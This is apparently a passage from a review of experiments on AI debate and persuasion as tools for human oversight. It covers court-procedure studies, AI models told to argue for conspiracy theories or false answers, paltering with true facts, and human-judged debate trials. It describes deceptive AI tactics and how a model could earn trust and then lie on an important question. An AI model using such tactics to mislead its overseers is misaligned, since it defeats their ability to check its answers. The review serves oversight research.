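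The gain also depended on how hard the problem was. On easy problems, students who read the exchange earned 45 cents, compared with 29 cents for students working alone. On hard problems they earned 12 cents, which was better than the 2 cents students earned alone but no better than the 13 cents they earned when the advisers gave no reasons. A student who answered every hard problem would average 12 cents by getting 62% of them right. Boudreau and McCubbins suspected that most students could not follow the arguments on hard problems, or that the exchanges had turned into accusations of lying.

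This is a problem for debate, which is meant for questions that judges find hard. The students had only a minute to decide, though, and the advisers were ordinary students who had just learned the answer. More time and better explanations might have helped.

The figures don't support the same paper's conclusion that an exchange of reasons closes the gap between students with high and low SAT mathematics scores. Without advisers, the stronger students earned 7 cents more per problem. With a free exchange of reasons the difference was still 7 cents, and when advisers had to pay $1 for each turn it was 11 cents. These differences were not statistically significant because the estimates were less precise. Both groups did better with reasons, but only with the $15 fine did the difference shrink, to 1 cent.

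Fines worked well even when they were small. An adviser who misled all the students in a typical session of 11 could earn $5.50, far more than the $1 fine, but the fine still raised the chance that an adviser told the truth by about 41 percentage points. Perhaps the advisers didn't expect to fool many people, or simply disliked paying to lie. An AI system that had learned from thousands of rounds which lies are profitable would be less likely to hold back. Some of the estimates are also erratic, so it is unclear how well the results would hold up in larger experiments. With a 50% chance of checking, for example, students lost 9 cents per hard problem, but when a $1 fine was added, they gained 43 cents.

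Both fines and checking required an experimenter who knew the answer, and an overseer who knew it would not need a debate. But during training, a developer could mix in questions with known answers, or thoroughly investigate a random sample of debates, and penalise any false statements. Checking half the time raised accuracy by 23 points without making the advisers reliably more honest. Adding the $1 fine for advisers who were caught doubled the gain, which suggests that occasional checks should carry a penalty.

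### When one side hides the decisive fact

In an adversarial procedure, the parties find and present the evidence, and the judge or jury mostly listens. In an inquisitorial procedure, which is common in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared the two in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. In their adversarial version, a referee stayed passive until the decision while two opposing parties controlled the facts. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties took part only as witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

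Which procedure worked better depended on what each party knew. In one set-up, only the party who deserved to lose knew the fact that would discredit his case. The inquisitorial procedure then brought the fact out more often and led to more accurate decisions. In the other, the party who deserved to win had a clue about what the opponent was hiding, and the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. Presumably the deserving party needed the clue to know what to ask about, and without it could add little to the referee's own questions.

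A debate between two copies of the same AI model that have read the same documents is closer to the second set-up, which is encouraging for debate. It would resemble the first if the liar had done private research or calculation that the critic could not repeat. With an obfuscated argument, the critic has no clue to follow and the liar has nothing to reveal under questioning.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees were still more accurate than adversarial referees, who tended to split the disputed sum equally. A debate judge who has to name a winner can't do that. The inquisitorial results are a reason to let debate judges question both speakers, although most judges know much less than the debaters about what to ask.

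### Biases that an opponent does not remove

In a 1972 experiment, John Thibaut and colleagues had either one person present all the facts of a case or two people present opposing sides. Decision-makers' initial bias influenced their verdicts less when they heard two presenters. This suggests that debate may help when the judge initially leans towards the false answer, though other biases can affect how the judge weighs what the two sides say.

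Signs of authority can make weak evidence look stronger. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, jurors rated the defendant's guilt higher when the expert's study had been published, but only if the study lacked a control group. A liar could exploit this effect by citing a published but badly designed study.

Professional judges are also fallible. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI advice in criminal courts, describes how a defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness can influence decisions. American judges often override computer-generated estimates of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and these estimates have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly so far. Overriding them isn't necessarily a mistake, since the judge may have information that the program lacks, and the programs make many errors. But giving judges more information doesn't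 guarantee that it will affect their decisions.

People sometimes ignore even perfect information. Some of Boudreau and McCubbins's students gave wrong answers even when the experimenter guaranteed that every adviser's statement was true. Students who had behaved oddly later said they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen. In an earlier experiment, McCubbins and Arthur Lupia paid people for predicting that a hidden coin had landed heads, regardless of how it had landed, and only 86% predicted heads. An overseer who uses paid volunteers as judges should expect some errors that no argument will prevent.

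Advocates may be biased as well. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) proposed that taking on the role of prosecutor or defence counsel leads people to build a coherent story for their side, partly without noticing. If AI debaters did something similar, a debater assigned the false answer might come to argue for it sincerely, and there would be no deliberate lie for cross-examination to expose.

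### Which parts of a trial AI debate copies

AI debates have opposing speakers, as trials do, and some versions include cross-examination. Some also let debaters show the judge verified quotations, which is a simple rule of evidence, but no debate has a gatekeeper who removes unreliable science before the judge sees it. This may matter less than it seems, because when Kovera and a colleague asked American judges whether they would admit an expert's study, the quality of the study did not affect their answers.

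Perjury laws punish a witness for lying even if the lie wins the case, whereas debate training punishes a speaker only for losing. Boudreau and McCubbins imitated perjury laws with fines in their experiments, but their experimenter caught every lie, which no real court does. A perjury rule for AI debaters would need a way to detect lies that does not depend on the judge's verdict.

Juries also deliberate, whereas a debate judge usually decides alone. The jury researcher Valerie Hans recommends letting jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial, and giving them tutorials on difficult science. Courts have to change their procedures to allow this, but a developer can build all of it into a debate. Tutorials might be particularly useful for the flaws that cross-examination failed to make clear to jurors. If a judge already understands why a test must give consistent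 scores, the critic only has to show that a particular test doesn't.

Finally, courts have a burden of proof, which determines the verdict when neither side has convinced the jurors. A basic debate has no such rule, so an unconvinced judge can only guess. Prover-estimator debate is closer to a court in this respect, because rejecting a fragile argument is like acquitting a defendant for lack of evidence.

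## AI systems arguing for true and for false claims

Several experiments have measured truth advantage by having the same AI model argue for the true side in some conversations and the false side in others. In most of them the model argues unopposed, as in consultancy, so they don't measure what a critic would add. On average, the models persuade people of false claims about as well as true ones. The main exceptions are when people already feel sure of the right answer and when the model has to be accurate.

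### One model on both sides

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 20% on average, and participants were nearly as sceptical two months later as straight after the conversation, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. Costello told the university that this fall was four to five times larger than his team had expected, so they rechecked all the data. But the AI argued only against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it succeeded because it was right or because it was persuasive.

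Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added the missing comparison between AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories, in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against the theory in a text conversation. In three of the four studies, the model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

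In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference could be due to chance, but arguing for the truth is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about one point. In Study 2, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracies just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

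Participants in Study 1 started at about 55 on average, so they ended near 69 or 43, depending on which side the AI took. As a judge choosing between "true" and "false", the average participant would have sided with the AI either way.

Although the averages don't show it, large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and his co-authors suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, but the rating scale may explain part of the gap. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person must start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by that much. Since the average start was 55, more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

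People in the first two studies also said that the model gave more new information and stronger arguments when it promoted the conspiracy, and that it seemed less adversarial. It was, after all, agreeing with something they found partly credible. (A pooled figure for all four studies points the other way, so this finding is less secure than the changes in belief.)

### Requiring accurate claims

Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 818 new participants and a new instruction for the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for a conspiracy, the share of its claims that an AI fact-checking tool rated as clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments for the conspiracy now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against still lowered belief by 11.0, so the instruction had created a truth advantage of about six points.

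Some of this advantage arose because the model didn't try to promote the conspiracy in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. These figures imply that belief still rose by about eight points when the model did argue for the conspiracy, roughly two thirds of the rise without the accuracy rule. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, the truth advantage shrank to about three points and was barely statistically significant.

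A speaker who says only true things can still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, a practice called paltering. For example, someone who claims that governments spray mind-altering chemicals from aircraft can truthfully say that planes leave white trails, that cloud seeding exists and that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens. None of these facts is good evidence for the claim. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

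Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is a problem for debate rules that rely on checking individual statements. If a liar quotes only verified passages, the critic has no false sentence to point to. The critic has to challenge the step from the facts to the conclusion, or supply the fact that the liar left out, such as the ordinary physics of how aircraft trails form. A debate gives the critic the chance to do this, while a fact-checker who rates statements one at a time may find nothing wrong.

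In Study 4, 1,272 people each talked to one of four of the most capable models then available. The researchers kept each developer's normal safeguards but again allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the models usually followed their instructions.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the conspiracy | Change in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
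|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, these three models raised belief by 20.1 points or lowered it by 20.3, again nearly the same amount. Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the evidence that a persuasive case for a falsehood doesn't need many outright lies.

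The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued for the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations in which the researchers asked it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%, so belief fell by 14.0 points on average. This shows that a developer can make a capable model that usually does not promote conspiracy theories. But the result is of limited use for designing a debate, because debate is meant to work even when the overseer cannot assume that a system is honest, and because a debater assigned the false answer has to argue for it.

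### Believing a claim and repeating it

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. On this measure, arguing for the truth was much more effective than arguing for the conspiracy theory. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and neither increase was quite distinguishable from chance. Gemini produced no reliable increase.

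Costello and his co-authors report that arguing against a conspiracy theory changed posting about 28 times as much as arguing for one. That figure includes the many conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to cooperate. The ratio was about three in conversations where the models argued as instructed, and this is the better measure of how people respond.

The gap persisted among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Perhaps people feared that publicly endorsing something that might be false would hurt their reputation. If so, that fear would help limit the spread of false claims on social media, but it probably wouldn't help a debate judge much, because choosing the wrong answer to a physics question is less embarrassing than endorsing a conspiracy theory. The posts were also hypothetical, since the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories.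 The changes in private belief are more relevant for predicting a judge's verdict.

### Where confidence protects the truth

Conspiracy theories differ from the official account in other ways besides being false, and everyone in Costello's studies started out unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers and varied how confident people were. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, and its instructions allowed it to make things up.

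The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer when it differed from their own. It includes only conversations in which the adviser's past record could not have influenced the comparison between true and false answers.

| Conversation | Average starting confidence | Adviser argued for the true answer | Adviser argued for the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Experiments 1 and 2 | about 92% | 84% | 57% |
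| First, Experiment 3 (no feedback) | about 87% | 65% | 59% |
| Last, Experiment 1 | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| Last, Experiment 4 (GPT-5) | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Last, Experiment 4 (human adviser) | 90% | 65% | 33% |

A clear truth advantage appeared only when people were confident, and not always then. The gap in Experiment 3 was small enough to be due to chance, and the gap for GPT-5 in Experiment 4 narrowly missed statistical significance. Jones and his co-authors therefore pooled 677 conversations with AI advisers from all four experiments. They estimated a truth advantage of about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

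Nearly all of this difference came from people who were right at the start. Among them, the estimated chance of switching to the false answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. For people who were wrong at the start, the chance of switching to the true answer fell only from 83% to 77%. Confident people who were right presumably knew something that counted against the AI's argument, while those who were wrong had less reason to reject a good explanation.

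This is discouraging for using a single adviser on hard questions, because the truth advantage depends on what the judge already knows. A judge who would otherwise be guessing can be persuaded of a true or a false answer. Judges also can't use their own confidence to decide when it is safe to listen, because participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence.

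The same finding is a reason to prefer debates that narrow a large dispute to a small one. In the prime-counting example, the judge only had to know that 91 is divisible by 7. An unopposed liar has no reason to raise a point on which the judge is both confident and correct. If a critic can move the argument to such a point, the liar has to convince the judge of something the judge knows is false.

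Conversation itself may also help people tell true answers from false ones. Experiment 3 gave some people a one-line hint naming the answer instead of a discussion. Among people who got no feedback, conversations about the first four questions persuaded them of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. The hints persuaded people of true answers 25% of the time and false ones 32% of the time. Advisers that argued for true answers had also been right about the earlier questions, which could have made them more persuasive. The same was true of the hints, but true hints were no more persuasive than false ones. This suggests that false answers become less persuasive when someone has to explain them.

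AI advisers sometimes conceded that the answer they were defending was wrong. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, but many people say day 5. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of the conversations. Across all questions, AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one.

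A debate designer shouldn't rely on such concessions. GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations. This was partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded 4.6% of the time when it defended false answers to the remaining questions. Training that rewards winning would discourage concessions further. When Jones and his co-authors excluded the few concessions from their pooled data, the overall truth advantage fell just below statistical significance, although the link with confidence became slightly stronger.

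The truth advantage of AI advisers may have another explanation. The models may argue better for whatever answer they would give by default, which for most of the questions is the true one. If so, the advantage would disappear, or even reverse, on questions that the model gets wrong.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Jones and his co-authors also varied how often the adviser was right during the first four conversations. In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, they switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, participants did not get this feedback, and four false answers in a row had no detectable effect on how often they switched (90% if the adviser had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong).

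Experiment 3 confirmed this with random assignment and a harder test. In the last conversation, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, an AI that had always been right until then talked 67% of people out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

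In Experiment 1, most participants switched to the consistently wrong adviser's answer on the last question, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had followed an instruction to mislead them. A careful overseer might do better, since these participants were mostly students who earned nothing for correct answers and whose conversations typically lasted about a minute.

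Overseers who use AI advice on questions that nobody can answer get no feedback of this kind, so long experience with a system may not make them better at resisting it. A developer who already mixes in questions with known answers to catch lies could also tell overseers which ones they got wrong. This is risky because feedback also made it easier for the adviser that had always been right until then to deceive people on the last question. A system that tells the truth on easy questions and lies on an important one would benefit from the trust it had earned.

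### AI and human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correctly answering two-choice questions involving trivia, illusions and forecasting. Some chatted with human persuaders, who earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was promoting. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each persuader promoted the true answer to some questions and the false answer to others.

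People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the true answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the false one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

The truthful AI roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer and the deceptive one roughly halved them, so Claude was about equally persuasive when arguing for true and false answers. Most people still answered correctly after talking to the deceptive AI, mainly because many of them already knew the answer. If Claude had been truthful half of the time and deceptive the other half, accuracy would have averaged 68.8%, slightly worse than with no adviser. It would have had to be truthful about 55% of the time for people to do as well as they did without it.

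Quiz takers did become less willing to accept Claude's false answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to accept its true answers didn't reliably change. They became much less willing to follow Claude after a question on which they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite its arguments. This result is more hopeful than the one from Jones's experiments without feedback, and the payment for correct answers may have helped. It again depends on a judge who knows enough to catch the adviser lying.

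Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human persuaders', and its persuasiveness was associated with words such as "completely" and "totally". AI persuaders have improved since then. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with both skilled human persuaders and ordinary people across 18,978 conversations.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and his co-authors recruited people as advisers alongside GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended up choosing the assigned answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human adviser. In the last conversation, the truth advantage was 32 points for human advisers and 15 points for GPT-5, a suggestive difference that could be due to chance.

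Much of the truth's advantage when humans argue seems to come from the difficulty of arguing for something one believes is false. Human advisers who argued against their own original answer won 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and only 26% when it was false. When they argued for an answer they had chosen themselves, they won 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI warned about its photograph game that people are bad at inventing lies, so experiments with human liars may make the truth look stronger than it will be against an AI system.

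Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, and one told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of such conversations. A truthful AI critic should therefore give an opponent fewer careless errors to exploit than a human critic would, but a one-sided experiment can't measure this advantage.

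### Explanations for wrong answers

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding an explanation makes a false verdict more believable. Their 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3 and selected by the researchers for quality.

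A wrong verdict from an AI system, given without an explanation, raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected than others.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move only half a point when an honest system confirms it, but 3.5 points when a deceptive system denies it. A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive explanations that both contradict what the person thinks, as Jones and his co-authors did. The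 study's trivia questions also call for some caution, because one published example of a "deceptive" explanation correctly says that aircraft black boxes are bright orange.

Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the stated reason would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. This is the most useful result for debate because it shows that people can sometimes notice without help that an argument doesn't follow. They might notice more often if a critic pointed it out.

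### When the deceiver has left

Costello and his co-authors corrected everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory. In Study 1, belief then fell by 19.2 points from its level after the first conversation, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. These results are much better than written corrections typically achieve, and they show that the new beliefs were easy to reverse within the same session.

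A debate would be harder for the critic than this experiment was, for three reasons. Participants first read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood it, whereas a debate judge has no neutral authority to say which speaker was lying. The second AI could also read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions that allowed the deceiver to make up evidence. And the deceiver never replied to the second AI, while the false side in Mourali and Drake's face mask experiment did reply.

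The deceiver had no reason to prepare for a rebuttal, either. A model that expects an opponent can use selective facts instead of claims that are easy to disprove, or warn the judge in advance about what the critic will say. Training against strong critics would presumably teach it these tactics.

In Study 4, the researchers also gave the second conversation to people who had first heard the case against their theory, and the earlier fall in their belief persisted. So the corrections did not succeed simply by reversing whatever people had heard first. But the researchers told the second AI to be truthful in both cases. To test whether truthfulness made the difference, an experimenter would have to let some of the second AIs use lies to argue against a truthful case that people had just heard.

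In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closer to a contest by showing people a wrong explanation and a right one together. Their AI fact-checker staged an internal debate about a claim, gave a verdict and showed users the transcript. When its verdict was right, it was nearly as persuasive as an article by professional fact-checkers at Snopes. Another 100 people, 25 in each condition, judged claims that the AI fact-checker had got wrong. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

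| What people saw | False claims that the AI called true | True claims that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| The AI's mistaken case | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| The Snopes article | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 68.0% | 75.6% |

The mistaken AI persuaded many people even though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Adding the Snopes article raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points. People who saw both the article and the AI's case did better than people who saw neither, but worse than people who saw only the article. The AI's case cancelled more than half of the article's benefit on false claims and about half on true ones.

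The two sides were not equally matched, since professional editors wrote the Snopes article and GPT-4o wrote the other side. The figures are also rough because each condition had only 25 people. Neither side could answer the other, so the Snopes article did not address the AI's particular mistakes and the AI did not have to defend them. A better test would use the same model on both sides and let each read and answer the other's case.

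## AI debates before human judges

Since 2022, several teams have presented human judges with arguments for a true answer and a false one, then counted how often the judges chose correctly. Accuracy after a debate has ranged from about 50% to 88%. Judges did best when the debaters could show them quotations that software had checked against a hidden text. They did worst on detective stories in which both sides used accurate facts but disagreed about what the facts meant.

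### Early tests with human debaters

OpenAI's physics debates had produced examples of obfuscated arguments but no win rates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) collected 2,944 short arguments and measured whether they helped judges. Fourteen experienced writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argued for the answers the researchers assigned them. Half of these answers were wrong, and the researchers picked ones that had tempted earlier readers. Each argument came with up to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

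The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could scroll through the story. One condition gave them only the story, a second added the quotations for both answers, and a third added both the quotations and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. Those who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

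The writers had worked separately, so neither side had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round in which professional writers attacked the argument for the opposing answer. The sixteen judges were the better half of a trial group. They had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% when they saw arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they saw only the quotations. The difference could be due to chance, and the ratio of right to wrong answers was the same in both conditions once the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining.

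The comparison was demanding, so these results are weaker evidence against debate than they seem. Finding the few lines that matter in a long text is a large part of a debater's job, and judges in the comparison condition already had those lines. The experiments therefore tested whether explanations help judges who have well-chosen evidence and can search the story themselves. The explanations didn't help, even though two people who rated a sample of the arguments thought those for the right answers were better.

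### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but did not let judges read the story. Human debaters had read it and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and they again did better after debate than after consultancy.

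An example from the two-round study shows how verified quotations can favour the truth. In the story, an alien ship has captured some people, and the judge must decide whether its main concern is delivering them unharmed to its masters, which is the correct answer, or to bounty hunters. The liar can quote the ship worrying that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged, and suggest that this sounds like bounty hunters. The truthful debater can then quote the ship's explanation, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." Because the quotation is verified, the judge knows the line is in the story without having to trust either debater.

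Under this rule, a liar can misinterpret the story but can't make up quotations from it. The story was written with one answer in mind, so it probably contains more lines that support that answer. A liar often has to take lines out of context, and an opponent who has read the same story can supply the context. In consultancy there is no opponent, so the judge would have to think to ask for it. The rule is less useful when the dispute is about something missing from the story, because no quotation can prove, for example, that bounty hunters never appear.

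Hiding the story from judges also makes debate look more useful than it did in the earlier experiments. A judge who has seen only a question and two answers can do little better than guess, so almost any relevant information will help. The 28-point gain over unaided judges in Khan's study therefore combines the benefit of hearing quotations with the benefit of hearing both sides. Michael's study separates these benefits better by comparing debate with consultancy, since a consultant can also quote the story. Debate's gain over consultancy was 10 points. Debate could add less in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, because their judges had the story in front of them and, without any arguments, were right on 81% of the questions they answered.

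### Judges with opinions of their own

Unlike an invented alien ship, COVID-19 is a subject many people have strong views about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on 121 claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. Experts had labelled the claims by checking them against journal articles. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. GPT-4o played both debaters in the debate sessions and the lone consultant in the consultancy sessions, and could cite reference sources. Judges could ask questions during the three rounds of each session, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

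| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges, mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics the advantage was under five points and could be due to chance. A statistical model that allowed for the same person judging several claims showed no reliable difference between the groups, so it is unclear whether debate helps one group more than the other.

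The study is also a weaker test of prior belief than it appears. Sceptical judges began almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would be right about a particular claim. Judges who are sure of the false answer are a greater concern for oversight. Among judges who started out wrong with at least 70% confidence, a third changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

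Debates protected correct answers better than consultancy did. Among judges who started out right but had little confidence, 12% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 41% after consultancy. Among the most confident judges who started out right, 13% switched after a debate and 27% after consultancy. The truthful debater seems to have helped mainly by stopping the liar from talking judges out of correct answers.

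The published figures also show that debate would reward honesty in training about twice as strongly as consultancy, where the AI has no opponent. Judges sided with a consultant in about 84% of sessions when it argued for the truth and about 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a gap of 21 points. In the debates, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a gap of 40 points.

On accuracy alone, how consultancy compares with debate depends on how often the consultant lies. If judges kept responding in the same way, consultancy would be as accurate as debate once the consultant argued for the truth about 70% of the time. If it did so 90% of the time, judges would be right in about 79% of sessions. Consultancy still wouldn't be safe, because judges would believe most of the lies.

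Judges' stated confidence was more useful after debate than after consultancy. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so an overseer would have done better to ignore the judges' stated confidence after consultancy.

### When the AI is usually right

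In most consultancy experiments, the speaker is wrong half of the time. People who check a real AI system usually expect it to be right, which can make them careless. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly.

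All participants could question an AI model before giving a final answer. Half of them first read one AI-written argument for each answer, in effect a single-round debate with no replies. Participants were right 55% of the time before getting any help, 69% after talking to the model, and 73% if they had also read the two arguments. The difference between 69% and 73% could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

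People who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer than people who had seen no arguments. They were also more often right when that answer was wrong, which is the case that matters most to an overseer. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference was too large to be likely by chance. However, people who had read both sides gave confidence ratings that matched their accuracy less well.

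A protocol can catch more errors without raising overall accuracy, because hearing a good case for the false answer also leads some people to abandon a true one. Suppose that hearing both sides raises accuracy by 20 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right. Judges then gain 1.25 points overall if the AI is wrong on a quarter of questions, but lose 3.75 points if it is wrong on only one in 20. An overseer might still accept the loss, since rejecting a few good answers may do much less harm than approving a dangerous one.

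Questioning the model helped some participants. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which participants answered correctly even though the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 40 of them, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking in several ways, or both. In another 20, the model changed its answer to the right one.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, focuses on a larger experiment in which nobody argued for the other side. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions to look into, written by the same model. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time,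 compared with 74% for those without it.

People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. On a specialised legal question, a layperson can easily search for 20 minutes without finding the exception that determines the answer, and then take the lack of contrary evidence as support. Specialists thought only 39% of the suggested questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

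This experiment is weak evidence of how well debate works, but it does support including a critic. People who already lean towards an answer tend to look for support for it, while an opponent has a reason to look for its flaws. The experiment also suggests that judges shouldn't know which answer the system would have given by default. This is easy to hide in a debate between two copies of the same model if the answers they defend are randomly assigned.

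Recchia and colleagues also examined data from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They found that on factual questions, participants who talked to the model longer were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy raises scores as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it wouldn't help them notice the errors of a model that knows more than they do.

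### Real facts and no quotations

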